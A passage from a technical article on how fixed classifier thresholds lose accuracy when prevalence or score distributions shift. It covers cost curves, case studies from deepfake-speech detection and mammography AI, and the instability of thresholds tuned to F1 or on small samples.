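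Because the excess loss is convex in prevalence, it at least doubles when prevalence moves twice as far in the same direction. Convexity also gives a ceiling on the excess, which can be calculated from the fixed threshold's false-positive rate. At zero prevalence the fixed threshold's whole loss is excess, which is 172 per 1,000 in the worked example. Between 0% and 10%, the excess cannot rise above the straight line joining 172 to 0. At 2% the ceiling is four-fifths of 172, or 137, while the true excess is 78. The ceiling is loose, but it holds whatever the score distributions are, provided the threshold really was the best one at 10%.

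If a model gives only a few distinct scores, the best-loss curve is made of straight segments, and the tangent argument needs an adjustment. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) gives an ROC curve with a corner where the slope changes from 2.4 to 1.5. The threshold at that corner is best whenever the required likelihood ratio is between those two values, which with equal costs means any prevalence from 29% to 40%. Keeping that threshold fixed causes no excess loss within this range. Outside it, the excess at first grows in a straight line instead of starting flat. If the operator tuned at exactly 29% or 40%, two thresholds would tie for best, and even a small shift out of the chosen threshold's range would cause excess loss.

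### How large the gap is

For smooth score distributions we can estimate the gap from a few quantities measured near the best threshold. Let $t^*$ be the best threshold at the current prevalence, and let the fixed threshold be a distance δ away from it. Write $\Lambda(t) = f_1(t)/f_0(t)$ for the likelihood ratio of a score. The derivative of the loss from the likelihood-ratio condition then becomes

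$$\frac{dL}{dt} = (1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,f_0(t)\left[\frac{\Lambda(t)}{\Lambda(t^*)} - 1\right].$$

This uses the fact that $\Lambda(t^*)$ equals the required likelihood ratio. Let λ be the slope of ln Λ at $t^*$, which is how much the log likelihood ratio rises for each extra point of score. Close to $t^*$, the bracket is approximately $\lambda(t-t^*)$ and $f_0(t)$ is approximately $f_0(t^*)$. Adding up the derivative from $t^*$ to the fixed threshold gives

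$$\text{excess} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,f_0(t^*)\,\lambda\,\delta^2.$$

The loss grows with the square of the distance between the threshold in use and the best threshold, for two reasons. If that distance doubles, about twice as many cases fall on the wrong side of the threshold in use. Those mistakes are also worse on average, because the two possible decisions are almost equally good for a case right beside the best threshold, and the difference between them grows as cases get further away.

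Under label shift, δ follows directly from the change in prevalence. The logarithm of the required likelihood ratio is the log-odds against a case being positive, minus ln r. If the log-odds of prevalence change by Δ, the log likelihood ratio at the best threshold has to change by the same amount in the other direction. Each point of score is worth λ, so the threshold has to move by

$$|\delta| = \frac{|\Delta|}{\lambda}.$$

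This is exact for bell curves of equal width, because ln Λ is then a straight line. It is accurate for small changes in other cases.

When prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the log-odds go from −2.20 to −2.94, a change of 0.75. Dividing that change by λ, which is 2, gives a threshold error of 0.374. The best threshold is now 1.32, where the density of negative scores is 0.167. The estimated excess loss per 1,000 cases is ½ × 950 × 0.167 × 2 × 0.374², or 22, compared with a true figure of 23.

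Replacing δ with Δ/λ turns the estimate into $(1-\pi)\,c_{FP}\,f_0(t^*)\,\Delta^2/(2\lambda)$. The slope λ is in the denominator, which partly explains why the same shift causes different losses for weaker and stronger models.

We can also write the estimate in terms of prevalence itself, using only quantities from the time of tuning. A small change from $\pi_0$ to π changes the log-odds by about $(\pi-\pi_0)/[\pi_0(1-\pi_0)]$, so

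$$\text{excess} \approx \frac{c_{FP}\,f_0(t_0)}{2\,\lambda\,\pi_0^2\,(1-\pi_0)}\,(\pi-\pi_0)^2.$$

Varshney and Varshney use this local approximation, in different notation, to derive how much a referee gains from finer categories. When there are many levels of dirtiness, the average excess is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of levels, so doubling the levels cuts it to about a quarter.

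In the worked example, the coefficient is about 7,075 per 1,000 cases. A fall of one percentage point costs about 0.7, and a fall of two points costs about 3. Over longer distances the two estimates come apart:

| Prevalence | True excess | Estimate from δ | Estimate from the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 23 | 22 | 18 |
| 2% | 78 | 56 | 45 |
| 1% | 113 | 57 | 57 |
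| 30% | 158 | 123 | 283 |

The estimate from δ works well down to a halving of prevalence. At 2% it is too low because it assumes that negatives are as sparse everywhere between the two thresholds as they are at 1.79, when they are about three times as dense at 0.95. It is also too low at 30%, where the fixed threshold is too high and the likelihood ratio at 0.95 is 3.9 times the required one, not 2.35 times as the approximation assumes. An operator could use either estimate to judge whether a small drift in prevalence is worth acting on, but should calculate the loss directly for a large one.

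### Faster or slower than the square

The last column of the table is too low when prevalence falls and much too high when it rises. The reason is that the curve bends by different amounts in different places. An exact expression for the gap is

$$\text{excess} = \int_{\pi_0}^{\pi} (\pi-u)\,\big[-L^{*\prime\prime}(u)\big]\,du,$$

where $-L^{*\prime\prime}(u)$ measures how sharply the best-loss curve bends at prevalence u. If the bend were the same everywhere, the excess would grow exactly with the square of the shift. In the worked example the curve bends about seven times as sharply at 2% as at 10%, and only about a fifth as sharply at 30%. The excess therefore grows faster than the square on the way down and slower on the way up.

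The square is exact in one well-known case, that of single probability forecasts scored by squared error. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) applies the same geometry to a forecaster whose penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. When the true probability is η, the lowest expected penalty is η(1 − η), which is a parabola. Announcing a different probability raises the expected penalty by the square of its difference from η, however large that difference is. Thresholded decisions rarely produce a parabola, so the quadratic rule holds only locally for them.

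### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte designed cost curves to display this geometry. In the simplest version, where both errors count equally, the horizontal axis is prevalence and the vertical axis is the error rate. Each threshold appears as a straight line from its FPR on the left edge to its FNR on the right edge. Taking the lowest line at each prevalence gives the *lower envelope*, which is the best-loss curve.

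To include unequal costs, Drummond and Holte change the axes and keep the lines. The horizontal axis becomes the share of the largest possible loss that would come from misses:

$$x = \frac{\pi\,c_{FN}}{\pi\,c_{FN} + (1-\pi)\,c_{FP}}.$$

The vertical axis becomes the loss divided by the largest possible loss, which a system would incur if it got every case wrong. At position $x$ on the horizontal axis, each threshold's normalized loss is $x\,\text{FNR} + (1-x)\,\text{FPR}$. Changes in the cost ratio and in prevalence both move the operator along this horizontal axis.

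In the worked example, prevalences of 2%, 10% and 30% correspond to x = 0.17, 0.53 and 0.81. The line for the fixed threshold is nearly flat, going from 17.2% on the left to 14.6% on the right, and the envelope drops below it on both sides. At 2% prevalence, the normalized loss is 16.7% with the fixed threshold and 10.1% with the best one.

The fixed threshold's normalized loss at 10% prevalence was 15.8%. When prevalence falls to 2%, the normalized loss rises slightly, even though the loss per 1,000 cases falls by a third, because the largest possible loss per 1,000 cases falls proportionally more, from 1,900 to 1,180. Anyone who reports that losses rose or fell after a change in prevalence therefore needs to say which scale they mean. Drummond and Holte warn that nobody can read an absolute cost off a cost curve without knowing the size of the costs.

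A cost curve contains the same information as an ROC curve. Each point on the ROC curve becomes a line, and the lower envelope of these lines corresponds to the ROC curve's convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging boundary around its points. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that if one model's hull dominates another's, its lower envelope does too. The slope at a point on the ROC curve, which is the required likelihood ratio S, becomes the horizontal position x = 1/(1 + S). A position on an axis is much easier to read by eye than a slope, which Drummond and Holte consider perhaps the main advantage of their plot.

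Cost curves also show when a model is not worth using. The diagonal that rises from the bottom left corner is the cost of flagging nobody, and the diagonal that falls to the bottom right corner is the cost of flagging everybody. A threshold is useful only where its line lies below both diagonals, a range that Drummond and Holte call its *operating range*. For the threshold of 0.95, this range runs from x = 0.17 to x = 0.85, or a prevalence of about 2% to 36%.

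Researchers can easily overlook these limits. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of methods for handling unequal costs. On one dataset, decision trees built after duplicating cases of one class beat the two trivial policies only between x = 0.28 and x = 0.75. The tests at cost ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 were outside that range, so they compared classifiers that nobody should have used under those conditions.

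A threshold chosen on benchmark data can be outside its range from the start. Drummond and Holte mention a public dataset of DNA sequences with equal numbers of positives and negatives, although the ratio in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20. If the two bell curves described its scores and both kinds of error counted equally, the best threshold on the balanced data would be 1.0, and it would make 159 errors per 1,000 cases at either ratio. At the realistic ratio, the best threshold would make 39 errors per 1,000, and flagging nobody would make 48.

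Two lines on a cost curve cross at the point where an operator should switch from one threshold to the other. In the worked example, the lines for 0.95 (tuned at 10% prevalence) and 1.79 (tuned at 2%) cross at a prevalence of about 4.7%. An operator limited to those two thresholds would use 0.95 above that prevalence and 1.79 below it.

The envelope shows the loss at the best threshold, but an operator who sets the threshold by formula may not achieve it. Drummond and Holte set the threshold of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probability model, to the value given by the formula for calibrated probabilities. The result was close to the envelope only around x = 0.45, and it was considerably worse than the trivial policies below 0.2 and above 0.7. The excess loss of a fixed threshold is therefore the most an operator could eliminate by moving it, and with a poorly calibrated model the operator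 may eliminate none of it.

### Averages over the whole range

If every value of x is equally likely, the average loss is the area under the line or the curve. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) shows that, for a fixed threshold, this area is the average of FNR and FPR. In the worked example, that average is 15.9%, and the area under the best-loss curve is 11.2%.

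They also compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree, averaging over all cost ratios in a similar way. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the naive Bayes model has an average loss of 0.51 and the tree has 0.375. With the best threshold for each condition, the losses are 0.095 and 0.209. A team that compared the two at the fixed threshold would have rejected the naive Bayes model, which has less than half the tree's loss when the best thresholds are used. Some of the difference between its fixed-threshold and best-threshold losses arises because 0.5 is a default that nobody tuned for this model, and not because conditions change. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also describe the best-threshold losses as an optimistic limit, because thresholds chosen on one finite data set may not be the best on another.

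A uniform average also gives equal weight to conditions that an operator will never meet. Drummond and Holte recommend weighting each value of x by its probability if an expert can supply even a rough distribution. In the worked example, the operator's prevalence might stay between 5% and 10%, and the average excess over that range would be far smaller than the difference between the two areas.

### What the geometry assumes

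The line is straight only if both error rates stay fixed, and they may change if a disease becomes milder as it becomes rarer. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, writes that researchers did not yet know how to use cost curves to handle shifting distributions within a class.

Tasche describes an intermediate case, in which the distributions within each class change but the likelihood ratio for any set of features does not. If the score depends on those features in the same way as before and carries all their information about the class, the formula for the best threshold still holds. But the error rates at a fixed threshold can change, so the line and the quadratic estimate based on the old distributions can both give the wrong loss.

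Each type of error must also cost the same in every case. In Elkan's credit-card example, a missed fraud costs the amount of the purchase. If fraudsters move to larger purchases, the average cost of a miss rises and the line becomes steeper, even if prevalence and both error rates stay the same.

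## When the scores move instead of the prevalence

Under label shift, a fixed threshold's false positive and false negative rates stay the same. Score shift happens when something like a new microphone, scanner or software version moves the scores, and it changes these rates even if prevalence stays at 10%.

### Three ways for scores to move

In the worked example, scores initially average 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At 10% prevalence, the threshold of 0.95 gives a loss of 301 per 1,000 cases.

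If every score drops by 0.5, the positives' average falls to 1.5, which is 0.55 above the threshold instead of 1.05, so the share of positives missed rises from 14.6% to 29.0%. The negatives' average moves further below the threshold, so the false-positive rate falls from 17.2% to 7.4%. AUC stays at 0.92 because the difference between each positive's score and each negative's score doesn't change. The loss rises from 301 to 357. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 would bring it back to 301, so the whole increase of 56 is excess loss (the quadratic approximation gives 57).

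If the spread narrows, the result depends on the point the scores move towards. If every score moves halfway towards 0, positives average 1.0 and nearly half of them fall below the threshold of 0.95. The loss rises to 484, although AUC is still 0.92 and a threshold of 0.47 would restore the old loss. If the scores instead move halfway towards 1.0, the excess loss is less than 1, because the threshold is already close to 1.0. If each class narrows around its own average, with averages still at 0 and 2 but standard deviations of 0.5, the classes overlap much less, AUC rises above 0.99 and the loss falls to 44.

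When only one class's scores move, only one error rate changes, and AUC changes too. If the positives' scores drop by 0.5 and the negatives' don't change, AUC falls to 0.86 and the loss rises to 445. Moving the threshold to its new best value, 0.68, would reduce the loss only to 430. Of the total increase of 144, about 129 comes from the model's weaker ranking and 15 from leaving the threshold where it was. If the negatives' scores rise by 0.5 instead, AUC falls by the same amount and the loss is almost the same, but the best threshold rises to 1.18. The operator therefore can't tell from a fall in AUC which way to move the threshold.

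| Change | Positives missed | Negatives flagged | AUC | Loss, fixed threshold | Loss, best threshold | Share of cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 17.2% | 0.92 | 301 | 301 | 24.0% |
| All scores drop by 0.5 | 29.0% | 7.4% | 0.92 | 357 | 301 | 13.7% |
| All scores halve | 45.8% | 2.9% | 0.92 | 484 | 301 | 8.0% |
| Only positives drop by 0.5 | 29.0% | 17.2% | 0.86 | 445 | 430 | 22.6% |
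| Only negatives rise by 0.5 | 14.6% | 32.7% | 0.86 | 441 | 430 | 38.0% |

When only the positives' scores drop, the share of positives missed doubles, but the share of cases flagged falls by 1.4 percentage points. Because positives are so rare, a team that watches only the number of alerts would probably not notice.

### The speech deepfake audit

Researchers usually compare detectors of synthetic speech by their *equal error rate* (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. Finding that threshold requires labels for the data being scored, which a deployed system doesn't have. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measures what happens when the threshold comes from older data instead.

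They used a published detector called SSL-AASIST and left its weights unchanged. Its developers had trained it on ASVspoof 2019 LA, a standard collection of genuine and fake speech. A higher score means that a clip is more likely to be genuine, so genuine speech is the positive class here, and a miss is a genuine speaker whom the system rejects. On 31,662 clips from the same collection (3,300 genuine and 28,362 fake), the equal error rate was 0.21%, at a threshold of 4.97. Zhou and Wang then applied 4.97 to two other collections:

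| Collection | Clips | Genuine | Equal error rate | Genuine rejected at 4.97 | Fakes accepted at 4.97 | Average of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 31,779 | 62.8% | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF (subset) | 30,592 | 3.8% | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

The last column is the *half total error rate*. It does not depend on prevalence, so the different mix of genuine and fake clips can't explain the deterioration. On In-the-Wild, some threshold would have given a half total error rate of 11.2%, so at least 28 of the 39.5 points come from the threshold. The model's ranking also became worse, but that added less to the error. The old threshold of 4.97 still stopped nearly all the fakes, so the main change near it was that the scores of genuine clips had moved below it.

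The audit then tested seven ways of realigning the scores or the model without labels. For each one, Zhou and Wang applied the same correction to the original collection, reset the threshold there and transferred it again. These are the results on In-the-Wild:

| Correction | Equal error rate | Genuine rejected | Fakes accepted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
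| Rescale the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 11.2% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% |
| Match the average of the model's internal features | 11.2% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 46.7% |
| Assume the top quarter of scores is genuine and the bottom quarter fake, and refit | 11.2% | 47.3% | 1.5% | 24.4% |
| Match the features' averages and correlations (CORAL) | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.2% | 43.7% |
| Rescale each clip's score against the 100 most similar new clips | 60.2% | 77.5% | 43.9% | 60.7% |
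| Rescale each clip's score against the 100 most similar genuine clips in the old data | 12.1% | 76.1% | 1.2% | 38.6% |
| Re-estimate the averages and variances that the network uses internally | 11.2% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 39.3% |

Zhou and Wang prove that the first three corrections could not have changed the equal error rate. Each correction is a strictly increasing function of the old score, so any cut-off on the new scores picks out the same clips as some cut-off on the old ones. (This is true of matching the average features because the model's last layer is linear, so the correction adds the same amount to every score.) These methods can move the threshold relative to the scores, but they can't improve the ranking. Zhou and Wang recommend treating any reported gain in equal error rate from such a method as a warning sign.

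Rescaling against similar new clips did the most harm. The method comes from speaker verification, where the comparison group contains only impostors. Here a fake's nearest neighbours were mostly other fakes, so the rescaling removed the difference between the classes.

The quarters method gave by far the largest improvement, although it still rejected nearly half of all genuine speech. It assumes that at least a quarter of the clips are genuine and at least a quarter are fake. On ASVspoof 2021 DF, only 3.8% are genuine, so at least 85% of the top quarter, which the method treats as genuine, was fake. The refitted system accepted every clip, so its average error was 50%. Because the top and bottom quarters never overlap, the refit also has no single best solution, and its result depends on when the optimizer stops. A longer run gave an average error of 17.4%, slightly worse than the 17.1%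 with no correction. None of the corrections was safe on both collections. CORAL reduced the average error on ASVspoof 2021 DF to 15.5%, but it had made things worse on In-the-Wild.

Zhou and Wang tested only one detector and one rule for choosing the quarters, and they note that a rule that accounts for the class mix might be more robust. They also weight the two error rates equally, which few operators would do, but a correction that accepts every fake would fail under any weighting.

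### Why matching averages can backfire

Two of the corrections made the detector reject even more genuine speech because they matched the datasets' average scores over genuine and fake clips combined. Only 10% of the original clips were genuine, compared with 63% of In-the-Wild. Genuine clips score higher, so the average would have been higher on In-the-Wild even if no clip's score had moved. Matching the averages removed this difference as if it were drift, which lowered every score, including those of genuine clips that already scored too low.

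The two bell curves show the same effect. Suppose every score drops by 0.5 while prevalence rises from 10% to 60%. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.7, because 40% of cases now average −0.5 and 60% average 1.5. An operator who sees only the averages concludes that scores have risen by 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from all of them. Positives end up 1.0 below their original position, and the old threshold misses 48% of them, compared with 29% before the operator's adjustment.

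When all scores shift by the same amount, matching averages removes the shift completely but introduces an error equal to the gap between the two class averages times the change in prevalence, which here is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The method helps if this error is smaller than the shift it removes.

An earlier success with mammograms met that condition. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, matched the whole distribution of scores from a new scanner to the distribution from a reference scanner. Between 1.8% and 2.5% of images were positive on every scanner, so prevalence could explain very little of any difference between the distributions. On one scanner, Youden's index rose from 0.30 to 0.65 without any labels. On the other two it barely changed, but the matching largely restored the intended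 balance between sensitivity and specificity. Mammograms from about 250 women on the new scanner were enough. The researchers advise against using the method automatically when the cause of the change is unknown.

### Mammography: same threshold, different machines

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect anybody's care (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They had chosen the thresholds using historical data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old data and the new, so its ranking had not deteriorated.

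The team raised the thresholds, and recall fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The second figure was still more than five points above the first reader's rate, and the target was a gap of at most two points. Confirmed outcomes were not yet available, so the team had to rely mainly on recall.

Kelly and colleagues list several causes, including newer machines, changes in how the human readers worked and a different mix of cases. The evidence that the machines contributed is fairly direct. In the historical data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Only 1.7% of all the women in that data had cancer, so a difference in cancer rates is very unlikely to explain the gap of 4.6 percentage points.

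A Swiss study shows something closer to scores narrowing towards zero. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. The median score was 3 out of 100 on Philips machines and 10 on Siemens machines. Among cancers that screening had found, the medians were 28 and 75. A single threshold of 23 therefore gave very different results:

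| Machine | Flagged at a threshold of 23 | Cancers caught at 23 | Own best threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers caught at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds reduced the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, while the system caught slightly more cancers. On Philips machines it still caught only 77% of cancers, so the threshold was probably not the only problem, although those machines accounted for only 35 cancers. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds with the highest Youden's index on the same mammograms they used to evaluate them, which makes the result look better than it is.

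Images from the same manufacturer can score too high in one setting and too low in another. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) used Swedish data to set thresholds for three AI systems on GE images, then applied them to Philips images. False-positive rates rose by 63% to 442%, depending on the system, whereas in Switzerland Philips images had scored too low. Thresholds set on Philips images and applied to GE images reduced false positives by 39% to 78%, but also reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33%. The women at the different sites were similar in age, breast density and the proportion with cancer, so the researchers do not think differences between them were the main cause of the shift.

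A software update can have the same effect as a new machine. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an image-processing upgrade that was hardly visible to the human eye. After the upgrade, an AI system's monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from 8–13% to 24–39%. The audit itself covered 498 British machines and found between two and seven versions of the operating software in use for each model within about a year. A hospital may therefore have to reset its threshold after an upgrade.

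Updating the AI system can also move the scores, by different amounts for different cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares two versions of one product on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share for cancers that appeared between screenings stayed at about 45%. AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928, so the new version changed the ranking of cases as well as the scale of the scores.

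### When prevalence changes too

In the worked example, a shift that all scores share moves the best threshold by the same amount, and this adds to the effect of prevalence. If every score moves by d,

$$s^* = 1 + d + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{10\,\pi}.$$

With the threshold left at 0.95, a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% causes an excess loss of 78 per 1,000. If all scores also drop by 0.5, the two changes mostly cancel, and the excess falls to 11. If scores instead rise by 0.5, the excess grows to 213, and the total loss of 333 is well above the 200 from flagging nobody.

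*Have I Seen Enough?* reports a real case of reinforcement, in which prevalence fell and scores rose, so both changes called for a higher threshold. The probe was applied to a new collection in which 13.1% of video windows were positive, down from 68.8% in the original, and its average score rose to 0.94. The old threshold flagged 99.3% of the new windows. Accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 86.8% at a threshold chosen for the new data, even though the probe still ranked the windows moderately well (AUC 0.75).

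Operators without labels often watch the share of cases flagged, which is

$$\text{share flagged} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

The share flagged depends on three unknowns, so it can't show on its own which of them changed. Suppose it falls from 24% to 20% in the worked example. If prevalence fell to 4.1%, the threshold should rise to 1.42, but if every score dropped by 0.17, the threshold should fall to 0.78. Raising the threshold to 1.42 when the scores have dropped causes an excess loss of 90 per 1,000, compared with 7 for leaving it alone. Lowering it to 0.78 when prevalence has fallen causes an excess loss of 64 per 1,000, compared with 34 for leaving it alone.

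The share of cases flagged can stay the same even when prevalence and scores have both changed. If prevalence doubles to 20% while every score drops by 0.3, the threshold of 0.95 still flags 24% of cases, but the excess loss is 157.

The share flagged can sometimes rule out label shift as the only cause. With both error rates fixed, it has to stay between the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate, which are 17% and 85% in the worked example. When all scores fell by 0.5, the share flagged dropped to 13.7%, which is below that range, so a change in prevalence alone could not have produced it.

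To tell a change in the images from a change in prevalence, an operator has to look at more than the scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that both can alter a model's outputs in much the same way. In their tests on mammograms, with samples of 250 examinations, comparing the outputs detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners. Comparing features of the images detected at least 80% with every trained feature extractor they tried. Comparing the outputs worked better for detecting changes in prevalence.

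Their method therefore uses both. It estimates the new prevalence from the outputs, resamples the old data to match it, and compares the image features again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the change to prevalence alone. If it remains, the images have changed, and a second comparison of the outputs checks whether prevalence changed as well. The first step is the weak point, because the prevalence estimate assumes label shift and can be wrong if the scores have moved. A change in the images also may not move the scores near the threshold, so an operator who detects a new scanner this way still needs some labelled cases to find out whether the threshold should change.

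## Thresholds tuned to F1 and similar measures, or on few positive cases

An operator with labelled cases usually tries every threshold on them and keeps the one that does best. The choice depends on the measure used to compare thresholds and on how many of the cases are positive. A change in either can move the chosen threshold even when the costs of the two errors stay the same.

### Prevalence inside F1

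*F1* is a common measure for problems with few positives. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses. As shares of all cases, these are π·TPR, (1 − π)·FPR and π·(1 − TPR), so

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}+\pi}.$$

The denominator of F1 is the share of cases flagged plus the share that are positive, so it changes with prevalence even when both error rates stay fixed, and so does F1. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, hold sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 90% while prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%. F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.02.

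The threshold with the highest F1 also depends on prevalence. Raising the threshold slightly reduces the numerator at a rate of $2\pi f_1$ and the denominator at a rate of $\pi f_1+(1-\pi)f_0$. At the maximum, the ratio of these two rates equals F1 itself:

$$\frac{2\pi f_1(t)}{\pi f_1(t)+(1-\pi)f_0(t)}=F_1^*.$$

By Bayes' rule, the left side is twice the probability that a case with score t is positive. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this result, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives it from score densities, much as above.

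The cost-based threshold is 1/(1 + r), so an operator who maximizes F1 is acting as if the cost ratio were $2/F_1^*-1$. In the worked example with two bell curves, where the true cost ratio is 10, this gives:

| Prevalence | Best F1 | Best probability threshold for F1 | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.77 | 38% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 31% | 2.3 |
| 2% | 0.40 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 6.5% | 14.5 |

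At 10% prevalence, the threshold with the best F1 misses 38% of positives and has a loss of 419 per 1,000, compared with a lowest achievable loss of 301. At 30% prevalence, its loss is 706, slightly worse than the 700 from flagging everybody. The cost ratio implied by this threshold also depends on the model. A better model has a higher best F1 and therefore a higher threshold, which implies that misses are less serious even though only the model has changed.

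Baygin and colleagues show the same conflict on simulated test data with 10% prevalence and a cost ratio of 20. Of the five thresholds they compared, the one tuned to F1 had the highest F1 (0.74) but also the highest cost, at 474 per 1,000 cases, compared with 280 for a threshold tuned to cost.

Lipton and colleagues point out that the decision about one case also depends on the other cases in the batch. A case with a 10% chance of being positive is flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch. If all the others have a 50% chance, the best expected F1 is close to 2/3, so a case needs a probability above about 1/3 to be flagged, and the 10% case is not.

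If a model has no information, the best policy for F1 is to flag everything. Lipton and colleagues saw this in a system that tagged biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They tuned a separate threshold for each term to maximize the average F1 across terms. For some rare terms that the model could not predict, the thresholds were nearly zero, and the system assigned terms such as "Platypus" to more than a third of test articles.

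### MCC, accuracy and balanced accuracy

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the flags, both coded as 0 or 1. If q is the share of cases flagged,

$$\text{MCC}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

MCC and F1 favour similar thresholds when positives are rare, even though some researchers recommend MCC for unbalanced data because it, unlike F1, takes account of true negatives. Crall (2023) proves that MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall as the number of true negatives becomes very large, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two quantities.

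*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It contains no prevalence, and the threshold that maximizes it also maximizes Youden's index. These are the best thresholds on raw scores in the worked example:

| Prevalence | Lowest loss (cost ratio 10) | F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
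| 2% | 1.79 | 2.25 | 2.31 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 3.30 | 3.12 | 3.07 | 4.45 | 1.00 |

Maximizing accuracy is the same as using a cost ratio of 1. The resulting threshold moves exactly as far as the cost-based one but is always 1.15 higher, and at 0.1% prevalence it catches fewer than 1% of positives. The thresholds for F1 and MCC move less than the cost-based threshold, so as prevalence falls they start too high and end too low. The cost-based threshold also shifts with prevalence, so a shift is not in itself evidence of a bad measure.

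Balanced accuracy has the same implied cost ratio as Youden's index, which at 0.1% prevalence makes one miss as bad as 999 false alarms.

Balanced accuracy can still suit other purposes. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing which language model should grade other models' answers when the aim is to estimate how common a behaviour is. The paper also warns that macro-F1, a common variant that averages the F1 scores of the two classes, still depends on prevalence.

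### Why few positives make a threshold noisy

Even an operator who tunes to the right loss has to use a finite sample. A sample of 1,000 cases at 2% prevalence has only 20 positives. In the worked example, moving the threshold a quarter of a point above or below 1.79 raises the true loss by only 4 to 6 per 1,000 cases. But each missed positive adds 10 to the loss measured on the sample, so one positive with an unusual score can outweigh the true difference between two thresholds.

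Halving the typical error in a chosen threshold takes about eight times as many cases. For two thresholds a distance δ apart, the true difference in loss grows roughly as δ² near the minimum. The sampling error in that difference comes from the cases that score between them, and for n cases it is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta/n}$. The two are about equal when δ is proportional to $n^{-1/3}$, so the typical error shrinks at that rate.

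This can make re-tuning worse than doing nothing. When prevalence falls from 10% to 8% in the worked example, leaving the threshold at 0.95 causes an excess loss of 3 per 1,000. Re-tuning on 1,000 new cases, 80 of them positive, causes an average excess loss of about 8 per 1,000, according to a large-sample approximation that treats the noise as a random walk around the true loss curve. The operator would need about 4,000 cases to match the old threshold. If prevalence instead falls to 5%, the old threshold's excess loss is 23 per 1,000, and re-tuning on 1,000 cases reduces it to about 7.

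Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this noise on real data. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, 10% of whom had major depression. Across the whole pool, the cut-off with the highest Youden's index was 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size and chose the best cut-off in each sample:

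| People per sample | Range of chosen cut-offs | Samples that chose 8 | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

All the samples came from the same pool, so none of this variation reflects a real difference between populations. Levis and colleagues note that many researchers who find an unusual cut-off conclude that their patients need a different cut-off from other people. The median study in the pool had only 194 participants and 28 cases of depression. When the team used a cut-off of 8 in every sample instead of choosing one for each, the average error in sensitivity was under 1 percentage point at every sample size.

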